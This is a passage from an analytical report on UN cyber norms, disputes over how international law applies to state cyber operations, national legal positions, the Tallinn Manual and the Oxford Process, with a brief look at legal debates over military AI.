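Diplomats left espionage out on purpose. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary on the end of the second working group, UN negotiations routinely exclude the subject, and the cyber groups discussed offensive operations only in general terms. It explains that no major power was willing to renounce such operations. Leaving out the most sensitive topics allowed states to agree, but the text does not directly address some of the main threats.

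The same gap covers gaining access to systems for later use, which the United States has accused China of at the UN. RUSI proposes a norm against states placing malware in another country's infrastructure in peacetime to disrupt it later. It concedes that this would make operations harder for an attacker and that the meaning of "peacetime" is open to dispute.

Victims cannot easily tell such access from espionage, so the proposed norm would be easiest to apply when investigators find code whose only use is disruption.

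RUSI sees one precedent for limiting espionage itself. In 2015 China and the United States pledged not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for the benefit of their companies, and G20 leaders endorsed the principle. The pledge did not cover spying on national security grounds. It collapsed after a few months, partly because China argued that stealing commercial technology to build up its own industry also served national security.

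Some of the positive norms have gaps too. Under norm (j), states should encourage the reporting of software flaws and share available remedies, but a government that finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own operations does not clearly breach the norm. Norm (i) covers "malicious" tools, and states insisted in the 2025 United Nations report that commercially sold intrusion tools can have lawful uses. Norm (k) protects only "authorized" emergency response teams, but Global Partners Digital points out that some teams are private or non-governmental.

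### Checklists for carrying out the norms

Officials have to turn the norms into laws, procedures and instructions, and few governments have publicly explained how they do this. Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the governments that have linked domestic measures to specific norms. UNIDIR offers a voluntary survey in which governments can assess their own progress, but only Czechia has published its answers.

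ASEAN's checklist is the most developed regional effort. ASEAN ministers accepted the norms in principle in 2018, and the checklist followed in 2025. For each norm, it lists suggested steps under five headings (policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomacy), along with training that might help. Governments can choose the steps that suit their priorities and resources.

Some of these steps directly concern a government's own conduct. Under norm (b), officials would draw up a framework for attribution decisions, and one suggested question is whether a formal attribution is in the state's interest. Under norm (f), they would coordinate with the military so that organisations with offensive capabilities agree not to damage critical infrastructure unlawfully. The checklist also suggests independent oversight, for example by a parliamentary committee. Other suggestions under norm (f) are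 more general, such as training legal officers, attending trade exhibitions and joining international dialogues. A government could complete most of the list without changing what its intelligence services do abroad.

The second working group tried to produce a checklist for all UN members. In 2023 states asked Gafoor, the group's chair, for a draft, and in 2024 they attached it to their annual report. Kastelic lists Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Ireland among the checklist's supporters. Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations, and Cuba and Iran opposed it.

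Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* nevertheless describes support for the checklist as broad. The group needed consensus to adopt it, so broad support was not enough. In July 2025 the group passed the checklist to the Global Mechanism for more discussion, "with a view to its finalization".

RUSI thinks the checklist would set a low standard even if every state adopted it, since its requirements include steps as basic as acknowledging receipt of a message. States could not agree to finalise the list, even though it is voluntary, and they added a reminder that each government may decide how to implement it.

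### Pawlak's study of the European Union

In a detailed study published by the think tank Interface in July 2026, Pawlak tried to trace the norms into EU laws, policies, institutions and partnerships. For each norm, Pawlak identified activities that would support its aim, then looked for corresponding EU measures. A measure counted if it served the norm's aim, whether or not it mentioned the UN. The study left out proposals still under discussion and everything that member states do nationally.

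Pawlak identified 55 activities within the EU, as well as projects that help other countries carry out the norms. Many of these activities are based on the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. NIS2 requires important organisations in 18 sectors to report significant incidents, and each member state to have a national incident response team.

Implementation appeared strongest where EU law creates duties and gives supervisors power to enforce them, notably in critical infrastructure protection under norm (g). The EU put the positive norms into practice more readily than the prohibitive ones. For norm (f), Pawlak calls the EU's role "rather limited", because member states keep control of their own national security. Measures supporting that norm include the EU's lists of critical sectors, its 2024 declaration on international law and regular meetings of national cyber commanders.

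The study shows that the EU does much of what the positive norms recommend, but it does not show that the norms caused this. Pawlak traces the EU's cybercrime laws to discussions in the early 1990s and finds that EU measures rarely refer to the UN framework. Pawlak calls it "alignment" when states helped shape a norm around what they already did, "adoption" when they take over a norm with little change, and "adaptation" when they tailor it to local conditions. The older EU laws look most like alignment, while the UN text's influence on newer ones is harder to judge.

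The finding about restraint also partly reflects the method. Member states control their own military cyber operations, and the study excluded national measures, so it was unlikely to find much under norm (f). Some of what it did find is ambiguous, since a meeting of cyber commanders could help them respect limits or help them plan operations. Restraint is also harder to identify than a positive measure, as Pawlak acknowledges, because an agency that decides against an attack usually leaves nothing for a researcher to count.

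### The dispute over new norms

Pawlak argues that studies of implementation can also help governments answer the claim by Russia and its partners that the existing norms have little practical value.

The second working group's later discussions of norms centered on whether to write new norms or carry out the old ones, according to Kastelic, who counted more than 800 statements on the subject over the group's eleven sessions. No state openly opposed the eleven norms. Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy because a small expert group had written them. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua argued that voluntary norms could not keep the peace, and Russia added that they benefited only states with more developed ICT capabilities. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the real problem was that states were not complying with their existing commitments.

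The complaint about legitimacy has some force. The General Assembly endorsed the norms unanimously, but most of its members had no part in writing them. The argument about effectiveness is a weaker case for a longer list. If governments ignore voluntary norms, adding more would not solve the problem, so the argument supports a treaty instead. Russia and several allies proposed one, but many of the states that want to focus on implementation reject the idea.

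South Africa, Egypt, Brazil, Singapore and China said that states could develop new norms while implementing the existing ones. The working group agreed in 2022 that the two were "not mutually exclusive", and it repeated this in 2025. The compromise changed few minds, and Kastelic finds that governments' closing statements still expressed opposite expectations of the Global Mechanism.

Kastelic's partial list of proposed norms includes proposals from Iran and Russia. Iran wanted states not to use ICT advances as a tool of economic or political coercion. Russia wanted states that dominate information technology not to use their position against others, and it wanted to rule out hostile information campaigns and unproven accusations followed by sanctions. These proposals would have restricted advantages that the United States in particular enjoys, which helps explain its lack of enthusiasm.

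Other proposals covered matters that the 2015 text omits. In 2021, China suggested that states should oppose the theft of important data from other countries' critical infrastructure, which would have restricted some espionage. South Africa proposed a norm on AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. None of the proposals on the list won consensus.

Some governments preferred to expand the guidance under existing norms. The United Kingdom, Canada, France and Switzerland, for example, wanted the guidance on norm (i) to include measures against the spread of commercial hacking tools. This approach lets states respond to new problems without reopening the 2015 text, but it cannot easily cover a problem that no existing norm addresses.

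RUSI finds none of the proposed additions compelling, but it does not consider the eleven norms adequate either. It wants states to update them for developments such as cloud computing and AI. It does not expect states to agree on new norms until the political climate improves, though it thinks they can start discussing them now.

### Norms on how operations are conducted

In *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what's the alternative?*, Brent, a former NATO cyber policy official, proposes accepting that offensive operations will happen and trying to make them safer. Under what Brent calls "technical norms", governments might agree to use only thoroughly tested tools, or to build in limits on how far a tool can spread.

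Brent illustrates the difference with two intrusions. In the SolarWinds case, which the United States attributed to Russia, the intruders entered only a small, chosen fraction of the networks they could have entered. In the Microsoft Exchange case, attributed to China, they broke into every server they could and left openings that criminals and others could use. Under a technical norm, the second operation would count as worse, even if both had the same purpose.

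Such a norm would cover part of what the word "intentionally" excludes from norm (f), since a duty to limit a tool's spread would apply whether or not the attacker meant to harm bystanders. It would do little about dormant code in a power grid, because a saboteur could test the code, confine it to one network and comply in full.

Brent concedes that governments would have to negotiate these norms with their adversaries and could not rely on traditional inspections. Those adversaries might also object to the premise. According to RUSI, Russia and China opposed direct references to the laws of armed conflict in the 2015 report because they thought such references would legitimise conflict in cyberspace, and they could object to a list of acceptable ways to attack on similar grounds. But a government could test its own tools and limit their spread without its adversaries' agreement, and it would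 have a selfish reason to do so, because malware that escapes can also reach its own networks.

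## The agreement that international law applies to cyberspace, and the dispute over how

The scope of norm (f) depends on what international law forbids. Governments have accepted since 2013 that international law applies to their use of ICT, but they still disagree about whether it forbids one state from erasing the files of another state's finance ministry.

### From the 2013 agreement to the 2025 report

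The third expert group, which included experts from China, Russia and the United States, accepted in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICT. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in a chapter of the volume edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, note that the group also recognised state sovereignty, human rights and the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act. After 2013 a government could no longer easily argue that international law did not apply to computer networks.

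In 2015 the fourth group listed the Charter principles it considered most important, including the bans on using force and on intervening in another state's internal affairs. It was more guarded about war, noting the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction "where applicable" but not naming international humanitarian law, from which they come. Distinction means aiming only at military targets, and proportionality rules out attacks likely to harm civilians excessively.

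The fifth group was meant to say more about how the law applies, and it broke up in 2017 over that question. Its draft dealt with self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law. In objections published that June, Cuba argued that the draft equated malicious use of ICT with an "armed attack", which under Article 51 of the Charter entitles a state to defend itself by force. Cuba said this would let governments that claimed to be victims justify sanctions or even military action. It also argued that invoking humanitarian law would legitimise war in cyberspace. The American expert, Michele Markoff, also made her view public, concluding that governments unwilling to affirm these rules believed they could act online without limits.

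Cuba's objection to self-defence had some merit, because a state that claims this right decides for itself, at least at first, whether it has suffered an armed attack and who carried it out. Both judgements are harder than usual with cyber operations. The objection to humanitarian law is weaker. That law applies once an armed conflict exists, whichever side started it, and limits what both sides may do. Leaving it out of a UN report makes the protection of civilians easier to dispute and does not restrain a government that wants to fight.

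The sixth expert group got around the problem in 2021 by adding qualifications. For the first time, the experts noted that humanitarian law applies, though "only in situations of armed conflict". They asked for more study of how and when its principles apply to ICT, and added that recalling these principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

Many states in the second working group tried to go further. Thirteen of them, including Brazil, Senegal and Switzerland, submitted a paper on humanitarian law. Another group, which grew from five states in 2023 to 21 in July 2025, proposed text on points where it saw views converging. The annual reports of 2023 and 2024 included none of the proposed language on humanitarian law. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) quotes the 2021 sentences again and lists humanitarian law among the subjects on which states had expressed views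 "without prejudice to their positions".

In July 2026, Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, regretted that the final 2025 report had not kept explicit language on humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The report left out the new proposals on humanitarian law but still quotes the 2021 wording. It also quotes the Charter's ban on force but does not mention the right of self-defence in Article 51, so the issue that divided the experts in 2017 remains unresolved.

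States agreed in the report that an operation too mild to count as force may still breach other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention, "depending on the circumstances", but did not agree on which circumstances. Gronke and Steinbrecher find that the main addition to the section on international law was a detailed list of ways to train officials in that law.

### The open questions

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether it is a rule that a foreign state can break by hacking, or only a principle behind narrower rules such as the ban on intervention. If it is a rule, a victim can call a disruptive intrusion unlawful without showing that the intruder was trying to coerce it; otherwise, much state hacking breaks no international law. Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore and South Africa are among those that told the working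 group it is a rule. The United Kingdom rejects that view, and Israel urged the group not to settle the matter in its reports.

States that accept the rule also disagree about what violates it. In its common position of January 2024, the African Union holds that any unauthorised access by one state to ICT infrastructure on another's territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. Under that view, much cyber espionage would be illegal. Costa Rica requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with the work of government.

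It is unclear how severe a cyber operation must be to violate the ban on force. Most governments that have addressed the question would compare the operation's effects with those of a physical attack, so one that derailed a train would count. They are less sure about an operation that causes no physical damage but closes a country's banks for a week. The answer affects how the victim may respond, because a use of force grave enough to be an armed attack permits self-defence. Austria and South Africa affirmed that right in the working group, and Singapore, New Zealand and Thailand said it also covers imminent attacks. Cuba, Russia and Syria called for extreme caution, for much the same reasons Cuba gave in 2017.

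States disagree about whether due diligence, the expectation in norm (c) that a state will act when others use its territory for attacks, is also a legal duty. If it is, a victim can hold that state responsible for failing to act without proving that it ordered the attack. France, Japan, Denmark, Czechia, Thailand, Iran and the EU regard it as a duty, while the United Kingdom prefers to discuss it with the voluntary norms. Thailand and Egypt would adjust the duty to what a state is able to do, but Colombia told the Global Mechanism that it should apply equally to all states, whatever their level of technology.

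A state harmed by a breach of international law short of an armed attack may still take countermeasures, such as disabling the foreign server used for the operation. These must be proportionate, involve no force and target the state responsible. A victim that misidentifies the attacker and takes countermeasures against the wrong state therefore commits a wrongful act itself.

Governments disagree about whether allies may help an injured state take countermeasures. Estonia holds that they may, which would matter to a small country that cannot respond alone. France holds that they may not. One of three national legal positions published or updated shortly before the July 2025 session argues that anonymity often leaves the injured state at a disadvantage and that countermeasures may be necessary to protect it, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.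 But anonymity also makes it easier to target the wrong state. China considered it premature to discuss countermeasures while questions about attribution and responsibility remained open.

Governments disagree about whether data is an object, which matters mainly in war because humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects. If data is not an object, an army that deletes a population register without damaging any equipment may not have attacked anything the law protects. Israel told the Global Mechanism that data "lacks a meaningful physical manifestation" and warned against carrying over rules developed for physical domains. At the same session, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to pay particular attention to protecting civilian data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

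### One wiped ministry, three legal answers

Suppose an intelligence service hacks into another country's finance ministry and erases its servers without making any demands. The machines are undamaged and technicians rebuild the system within three weeks, but until then the ministry cannot collect taxes or pay salaries.

In 2022, a ransomware attack crippled several Costa Rican ministries and led the country to declare a national emergency, according to RUSI. Under the legal position Costa Rica published the following year, wiping a government's servers would breach sovereignty on two grounds, because it would stop the servers from working and because it would interfere with a function that belongs to government. The victim could demand reparation and, if it had identified the responsible state, take countermeasures.

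The United Kingdom would instead ask whether the operation was an unlawful intervention, which requires coercion. In a 2022 speech, its attorney general described coercion as depriving a state of control over matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as economic stability. Preventing a state from collecting taxes or paying salaries for three weeks might qualify. Destroying a minor archive overnight probably would not, in which case the victim could respond only with unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. When New Zealand discussed non-intervention at the Global Mechanism in July 2026, it acknowledged that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive.

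Under the position Israel published in 2020, a cyber operation counts as a use of force when it is expected to cause physical damage, injury or death, so wiping data alone would not qualify. Israel is also cautious about treating sovereignty as a rule in cyberspace, which leaves the victim state without a clear breach to allege.

If the two countries were at war, the disagreement would be greater. Costa Rica holds that civilian data is a civilian object and that an operation counts as an attack if it causes a loss of functionality, so wiping the data would be an unlawful attack on civilian property unless the ministry's system was a military target. Israel holds that only tangible things are objects and that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical harm, so the law on attacks would not cover the deleted tax records.

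In peacetime these differences could make a crisis worse. A government that shared Costa Rica's view might disable the intruder's servers as a countermeasure. If the intruder shared the British view and thought its own operation lawful, it would see the response as the first breach of international law and might retaliate.

### How many states have taken a position

Since UN reports leave such cases open, most of the detail is in papers that governments publish themselves. Governments had published 23 of these national positions when the second working group began in December 2021, and 35 when it ended in July 2025. Belgium and Slovenia have since added theirs, bringing the total to 37.

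Regional texts cover many more states. The African Union's common position covers 55 members. The EU's declaration covers 27, and the Council of the EU adopted it on 18 November 2024, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery. Another 21 states outside both unions have published national positions. That makes 103 in total, which supports the EU's claim that over 100 states have now set out their views, but nearly two-thirds of them have done so only through a regional text. Even in NATO, whose members often coordinate on cyber policy, only 17 of 32 allies had their own position in early 2026, and five, including Turkey, had neither a national nor a regional one.

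Lack of expertise is one reason some states have not published a position on how international law applies to cyberspace. Many states were interested in writing one but had no clear method for doing so, according to a text published by the Council of Europe about a project begun in 2023. Kiribati told the Global Mechanism that the officer who would draft its position also had to do "everything else".

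Talita Dias, the legal contributor to RUSI's comments, considers the national positions the working group's main legacy on international law, though governments wrote them outside the formal negotiations. The positions have some practical force, since a government that has published one can expect others to quote it back. They may also help form customary law, but they are better evidence of what states believe the law requires than of what states do, and many contradict one another on the points that matter most in a dispute.

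### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia wants a treaty. With Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, it presented the working group with a concept for a UN convention on information security, which China, Cuba and Iran also supported. Russia argues that existing law does not cover some features of ICT. In 2020 it complained that the UN texts affirmed general principles without establishing who could apply them, how, and in what circumstances. It also holds that only a universal treaty can make states accountable for breaches. In July 2026 its delegation again placed "particular emphasis" on binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB.

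The United States and its allies reply that international law is neutral about technology, so the gaps are in states' understanding of the law rather than in the law itself. The United States argued in 2020 that proposing new rules was premature before states understood how the existing ones applied. South Korea told the Global Mechanism that existing law is sufficient and that states should focus on clarifying and implementing it.

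Some smaller states have a more practical objection to starting on a treaty now. Kiribati, which had sent three people to the session, said that three years of negotiating the UN cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all of its delegation's capacity and left its networks no better defended. It wants to learn to use the existing law first. Brazil, Egypt and the Philippines see no conflict between clarifying the law and eventually adding to it. Cameroon would consider new obligations if a careful study found real gaps.

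Russia is right that the agreed texts do not settle particular cases. But a treaty that did would require states to accept the thresholds and definitions they have refused to write into non-binding reports. The allied case also has a weakness, because its supporters have spent more than a decade asking for clarification and disagree among themselves on questions as basic as whether hacking can violate sovereignty.

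Legal uncertainty can also be useful to governments that conduct cyber operations. They can operate close to an unclear legal limit and deny having crossed it, while still being able to accuse others of crossing it. Governments do not give this as their reason for resisting clearer text, so the evidence for it is indirect. In July 2025 Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom asked for specific language on when an operation amounts to a use of force. Russia and Israel both resisted. They have opposite views on a treaty, so their disagreement over a treaty cannot explain why both resisted this language.

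Israel's stated reason is that states' views differ too widely for anyone to declare what the law is, and that lawyers should first study what makes the technology different. This reason may well be sincere, but the position also preserves Israel's freedom of action. However, several governments with advanced cyber forces, including the United Kingdom, France and the United States, have published fairly detailed positions. A wish for ambiguity therefore explains resistance on particular points better than it explains the whole stalemate.

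Both camps like scenario exercises, in which participants apply the law to invented incidents. UNIDIR held a workshop of this kind in November 2023 with support from China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Western governments hoped that such exercises would produce common understandings, while Russia and Iran thought they would show the need for a treaty. Despite this support, states left scenario exercises out of the legal section of the 2025 report. At the Global Mechanism's first meeting, in March 2026, delegates widely agreed that much legal work remained but not on how to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The 33 states led by Switzerland have since proposed scenarios involving hospitals, water systems and energy networks, which would suit the thematic groups' planned work on critical infrastructure.

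### The same formula for military AI

States in the autonomous weapons group also began by agreeing that existing law applies. In their 2019 guiding principles, they stated that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

As in cyber, the dispute moved to what the law requires. In 2025 most states in the group supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun and colleagues report that they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement. On the American view, an army could lawfully use a weapon without this degree of control if it respected distinction,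 proportionality and the other existing requirements.

The military AI resolutions take the same approach to a wider range of systems. In the 2024 text, the General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to the matters it governs at every stage of a military AI system's life. Like the 2013 cyber report, the text rejects the idea of a legal vacuum without deciding particular cases. For example, it does not specify how thoroughly a commander must check a list of targets proposed by software. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, hold that humans have the duty to comply with the law even when software supports their decisions. This identifies who is responsible but not how much checking the duty involves. In his 2025 report on military AI, the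 UN Secretary-General still listed uncertainty about how international law applies among his main concerns.

Humanitarian law was easier to include in the military AI discussions than in the cyber ones, where states did not name it until 2021 and then added disclaimers. The autonomous weapons group works under a humanitarian law treaty and its subject is weapons, so nobody could plausibly object that mentioning the law of war would militarise the topic. The resolutions could be explicit because the Assembly adopted them by vote, so opponents could not block the clause as they had blocked new language on humanitarian law in the cyber reports.

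The dispute over whether existing law is enough or new rules are needed has also arisen over autonomous weapons, but with different sides. In September 2025, 42 parties to the weapons convention said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, without specifying whether it should be binding. Others replied that existing law was sufficient and that the group should focus on clarifying it. Austria, which gives priority to clarifying existing law in the cyber talks, sponsored a 2025 General Assembly resolution that looks ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia, the leading advocate of a cyber treaty, voted against it. Both governments judge a proposed instrument by what it would restrict, so their positions on a cyber treaty are a poor guide to what they will accept for military AI.

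## The Tallinn Manual as a way to interpret existing law

UN reports leave cases such as the wiped finance ministry open, so government lawyers who have to advise on one often start with the Tallinn Manual, which no government has adopted. In it, invited experts set out how they think existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, Estonia, hosts the project. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, directed both published editions and now co-directs a similar manual on military AI.

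### How the experts write it

NATO accredits the centre (CCDCOE), but the manual is not NATO policy. The centre describes the text as the view of its authors alone, not of NATO, the centre itself or its sponsoring countries. Experts who work for governments take part in a personal capacity. In the introduction to the 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the editors warn against treating an official's participation as a sign of their government's views.

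The manual consists of numbered rules, each followed by a commentary. The rules are meant to describe existing law, and every expert had to agree to each one, as Schmitt explained in a 2017 article for Just Security, an online law journal. The commentary gives the rule's basis in treaties and custom, explains how the group applied it to computer networks, and records where the experts disagreed.

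Because the rules required unanimity, many of the disputes end up in the commentary. Experts who cannot agree on a threshold can still adopt a rule in general terms and explain their disagreement in the commentary below it. A lawyer who reads only the rules will see more agreement than the group reached. Schmitt calls the commentary the more significant part for this reason, in an article based on a chapter about expert manuals in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*.

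| Edition | Scope | Experts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2013) | Use of force, self-defence and armed conflict | 20 | 95 |
| Second (2017) | The same, plus peacetime law | 19 | 154 |
| Third (begun in 2021) | Revision in light of what states have since said and done | Not comparable | Not yet fixed |

The experts began work in 2009, after cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 had left governments unsure how to classify such operations. Their *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* dealt mainly with the most serious cases. A commentator in Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* admired the manual but thought it had modest practical importance, because almost all cyber conflict stays below the level of an armed attack.

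The second edition filled that gap with rules on sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights, diplomatic law and other peacetime subjects. Governments were also more involved. The Dutch foreign ministry convened meetings, known as the Hague Process, where the project's leaders discussed drafts with representatives of more than 50 states and international organisations. Schmitt says the leaders often changed the text in response. The leaders also sent sections to more than 50 outside reviewers. Taking part did not mean that a government approved the manual, and a Dutch official described it to Lawfare as a source of "academic interpretation".

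When the University of Reading announced the third edition, Schmitt said it was being written because states were now taking their own positions. CCDCOE opened an online tool for experts anywhere to suggest changes to the 2017 text. The security company Binary Defense described the revision as a five-year project with three main authors and 20 reviewers. Schmitt's slide presentation *Law Formation and Development*, which also lists a 2023 naval manual, still marked the third edition as ongoing.

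The expert groups for the first two editions proposed readings of the law before most governments had published any. The group for the new edition will have to consider the published national positions and decide how to treat a unanimously adopted rule that some of those governments reject.

### The sovereignty rule and how states received it

Under Rule 4 of the 2017 edition, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. All the experts accepted this wording, which commits them to treating sovereignty as a rule. But the wording is almost circular, because it doesn't say what counts as a violation.

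The commentary offers two grounds for finding a violation. The first is the effect on the victim's territory. The experts treated physical damage and lasting loss of functionality as violations, but they disagreed about lesser harm, such as planting malware, deleting data, installing a backdoor or overloading a website for a few hours. The second is interference with work that only a government does, which can be a violation without physical effects. Most of the experts would also have applied the rule when an operation meant to disrupt essential government services took effect outside the victim's territory, for instance on a server abroad.

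Whether wiping the finance ministry's data is a violation on the first ground is unclear, because the experts disagreed about whether deleting data counts. The second ground points more clearly to a violation.

Governments disagree about the rule. Costa Rica's 2023 position closely follows the experts' two grounds, while the African Union goes further than the experts by objecting to any unauthorised access. The United Kingdom rejected the rule in a May 2018 speech by its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, fifteen months after the second edition came out. In 1999, US Defense Department lawyers wrote that other states might well come to regard an unauthorised intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, but the department was more sceptical in a memorandum of January 2017.

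In the Lieber Institute article, Schmitt presents growing acceptance of the sovereignty rule as the leading example of the manual's influence and calls the opposing view an outlier. States' published positions largely support his view that the rule exists, but they are weaker evidence that the manual persuaded anyone. A state with modest cyber forces has good reason to favour a rule that protects it from stronger states, even without the manual. The African Union and Costa Rica would disagree about most cases of espionage, so states have moved closer on whether the rule exists than on the threshold for violating it, which the experts had left open.

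Governments disagree about whether data counts as an "object" in the law of war. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought it did not. In later statements collected in Schmitt's slides (2024), Denmark broadly agrees with that view, while France treats data as an object, focusing on content rather than program code. Schmitt proposed that states promise not to interfere with essential civilian services, as a matter of policy if the law does not already require it. Such a commitment would protect a payroll system even while lawyers disagree about what counts as an object.

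### What states did in eleven incidents

In position papers, governments state their views of the law before an incident occurs. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), by the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, examines whether governments use the Tallinn rules when one does. It covers eleven cyber operations from the years after the manual's first edition and compares what the states involved did and said with the manual's rules, including those on force, self-defence, sovereignty and countermeasures.

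In one case, the United States blamed hackers working for Iran for a campaign against American banks. The Justice Department charged seven Iranians under US criminal law, and Washington enlisted other governments' help. US officials described the campaign as crimes against American companies. Other governments cannot learn from such an indictment which rule of international law, if any, the United States thought Iran had broken.

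Efrony and Shany concluded from the eleven cases that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They found that governments treated international law as optional, invoking it when it suited them, pursued legal and non-legal courses of action in parallel, and enforced the law more firmly against some breaches than others. However, they saw one reason states might become more receptive to the rules, which was that governments that want to respond to an attack together need a shared account of what was wrong with it.

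The study is good evidence that states seldom used the rules in public, but weaker evidence that they rejected them, because a government may stay silent when it doubts a rule, cannot reveal its evidence, or wants to keep the option of acting the same way itself. The researchers also could not see confidential legal advice. Schmitt believes the manual has had even more influence in private, but he calls that evidence anecdotal, and he is judging his own project.

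Governments have cited the manual more openly in documents that don't respond to a particular crisis. Schmitt lists the French and Danish military manuals, several Dutch policy statements and an Australian strategy. This is consistent with the 2018 findings, because a foreign ministry can quote Rule 4 in a position paper and still leave it out of its next public accusation, where naming the rule would invite others to apply it to the ministry's own country.

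### Disputes over the manual's authority

Reviewers of the first edition called its approach NATO-centric. In 2015 Huang Zhixiong, a professor at Wuhan University in China, criticised it for setting too low a threshold, a complaint close to Cuba's objection in the UN talks of 2017. The second group drew on a wider range of countries and legal traditions, and Schmitt says this improved both the text and its standing. However, the organisers still pick the members, and a government that distrusts the organisers has little reason to trust their selection.

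*Principles of International Law in Cyberspace*, a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a group of Chinese and European legal experts that is also open to officials and publishes joint reports on where the two sides agree and diverge. Neither side can present the outcome as the other's project. But a legal adviser who has to classify an incident gets less help from a list of agreed points than from the Tallinn Manual's 154 rules with commentary.

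The Tallinn Manual's claim to describe existing law has also drawn criticism. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, a response to Efrony and Shany, quotes a description of the manual's aim as stating "what is the law, right now", where "now" was June 2012 (*lex lata* means the law as it stands). Very little state practice on cyber operations was public in 2012, so the experts had to reason by analogy, and choosing between analogies partly means choosing what the law should be. Schmitt nearly concedes this when he credits the manuals with "innovative ways to interpret" old rules, such as counting loss of functionality as damage.

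He replies that the commentary sets out every reasonable view on unsettled points, so states could usually find support for their own. That answers the criticism for anyone who reads the commentary. It also helps explain the manual's popularity, since a text that opposing governments can all use to support their positions is easy to cite, though it does less to narrow their differences.

Another worry is that experts end up interpreting the law when governments don't. Rebecca Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* uses "interpretation catalyst" for anything that makes a government decide what a legal rule means. An invitation to comment on a draft can have that effect. It can also influence who in the government decides, and therefore what they decide. If a government still says nothing, other lawyers may come to rely on the experts' interpretation because they have no better one.

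Under the statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of leading scholars are only a "subsidiary means" of finding out what the law is. A state's silence can count as acceptance of a customary rule, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction, and a book by private experts, such as the Tallinn Manual, hardly calls for one. Schmitt himself would prefer governments to take the lead, but he argues that scholars step in because most government lawyers have too many other duties to master a narrow field.

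Governments have said more about their legal positions since 2017, partly with help from people involved with the manual. The Netherlands funded week-long courses for officials in many countries. At the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2024), one session on settling disputes peacefully covered the manual alongside the UN reports and the Charter. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* announced a handbook that the university produced with CCDCOE and the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries to help governments write a national position.

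Small legal departments need this kind of help. Schmitt says the course instructors presented the options without promoting the manual's answers. But when a government learns the subject partly from the manual and then publishes a similar position, the similarity does not independently confirm that the experts described the law correctly.

### The Oxford Process

In 2020, cyberattacks disrupted hospitals in the Czech Republic, including the university hospital in Brno. According to Temple Law, its professor Duncan Hollis and Dapo Akande of Oxford convened lawyers to establish how existing law protected health care. Their project became the Oxford Process. It began in May 2020 in partnership with Microsoft, according to *Behind the scenes*, an account by ELAC, the Oxford institute that runs the process.

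The Tallinn experts started from legal doctrines and worked towards cases, while the Oxford lawyers start from something that needs protection and write a short list of what existing law requires. Just Security's *Oxford Statement on Cyber and International Law* collects statements on electoral interference (October 2020), information operations (June 2021) and ransomware (October 2021). The information operations statement was the fourth in little more than a year, whereas each edition of the Tallinn Manual took several years. The statement's preamble, in ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, refers to false claims then circulating about COVID-19 treatments and vaccines.

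Lawyers who disagree about sovereignty can sign the same statement that cyberattacks on hospitals are unlawful, because each may have a different reason for thinking so. But a statement of a few paragraphs has little room to explain how much disruption a cyberattack must cause before it breaches international law.

ELAC's *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* (2022), a compendium of the project's work, suggests the method's limits. Its part on ransomware includes a joint statement, but its part on countermeasures lists only a workshop report and two background papers, one of them on whether other states may help the victim. Joint statements seem to suit subjects on which most lawyers already agree about the outcome.

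Governments can draw on both the Tallinn process and the Oxford statements. New Zealand's national position cites both as examples of expert work on how the law applies.

### The manual now in preparation for military AI

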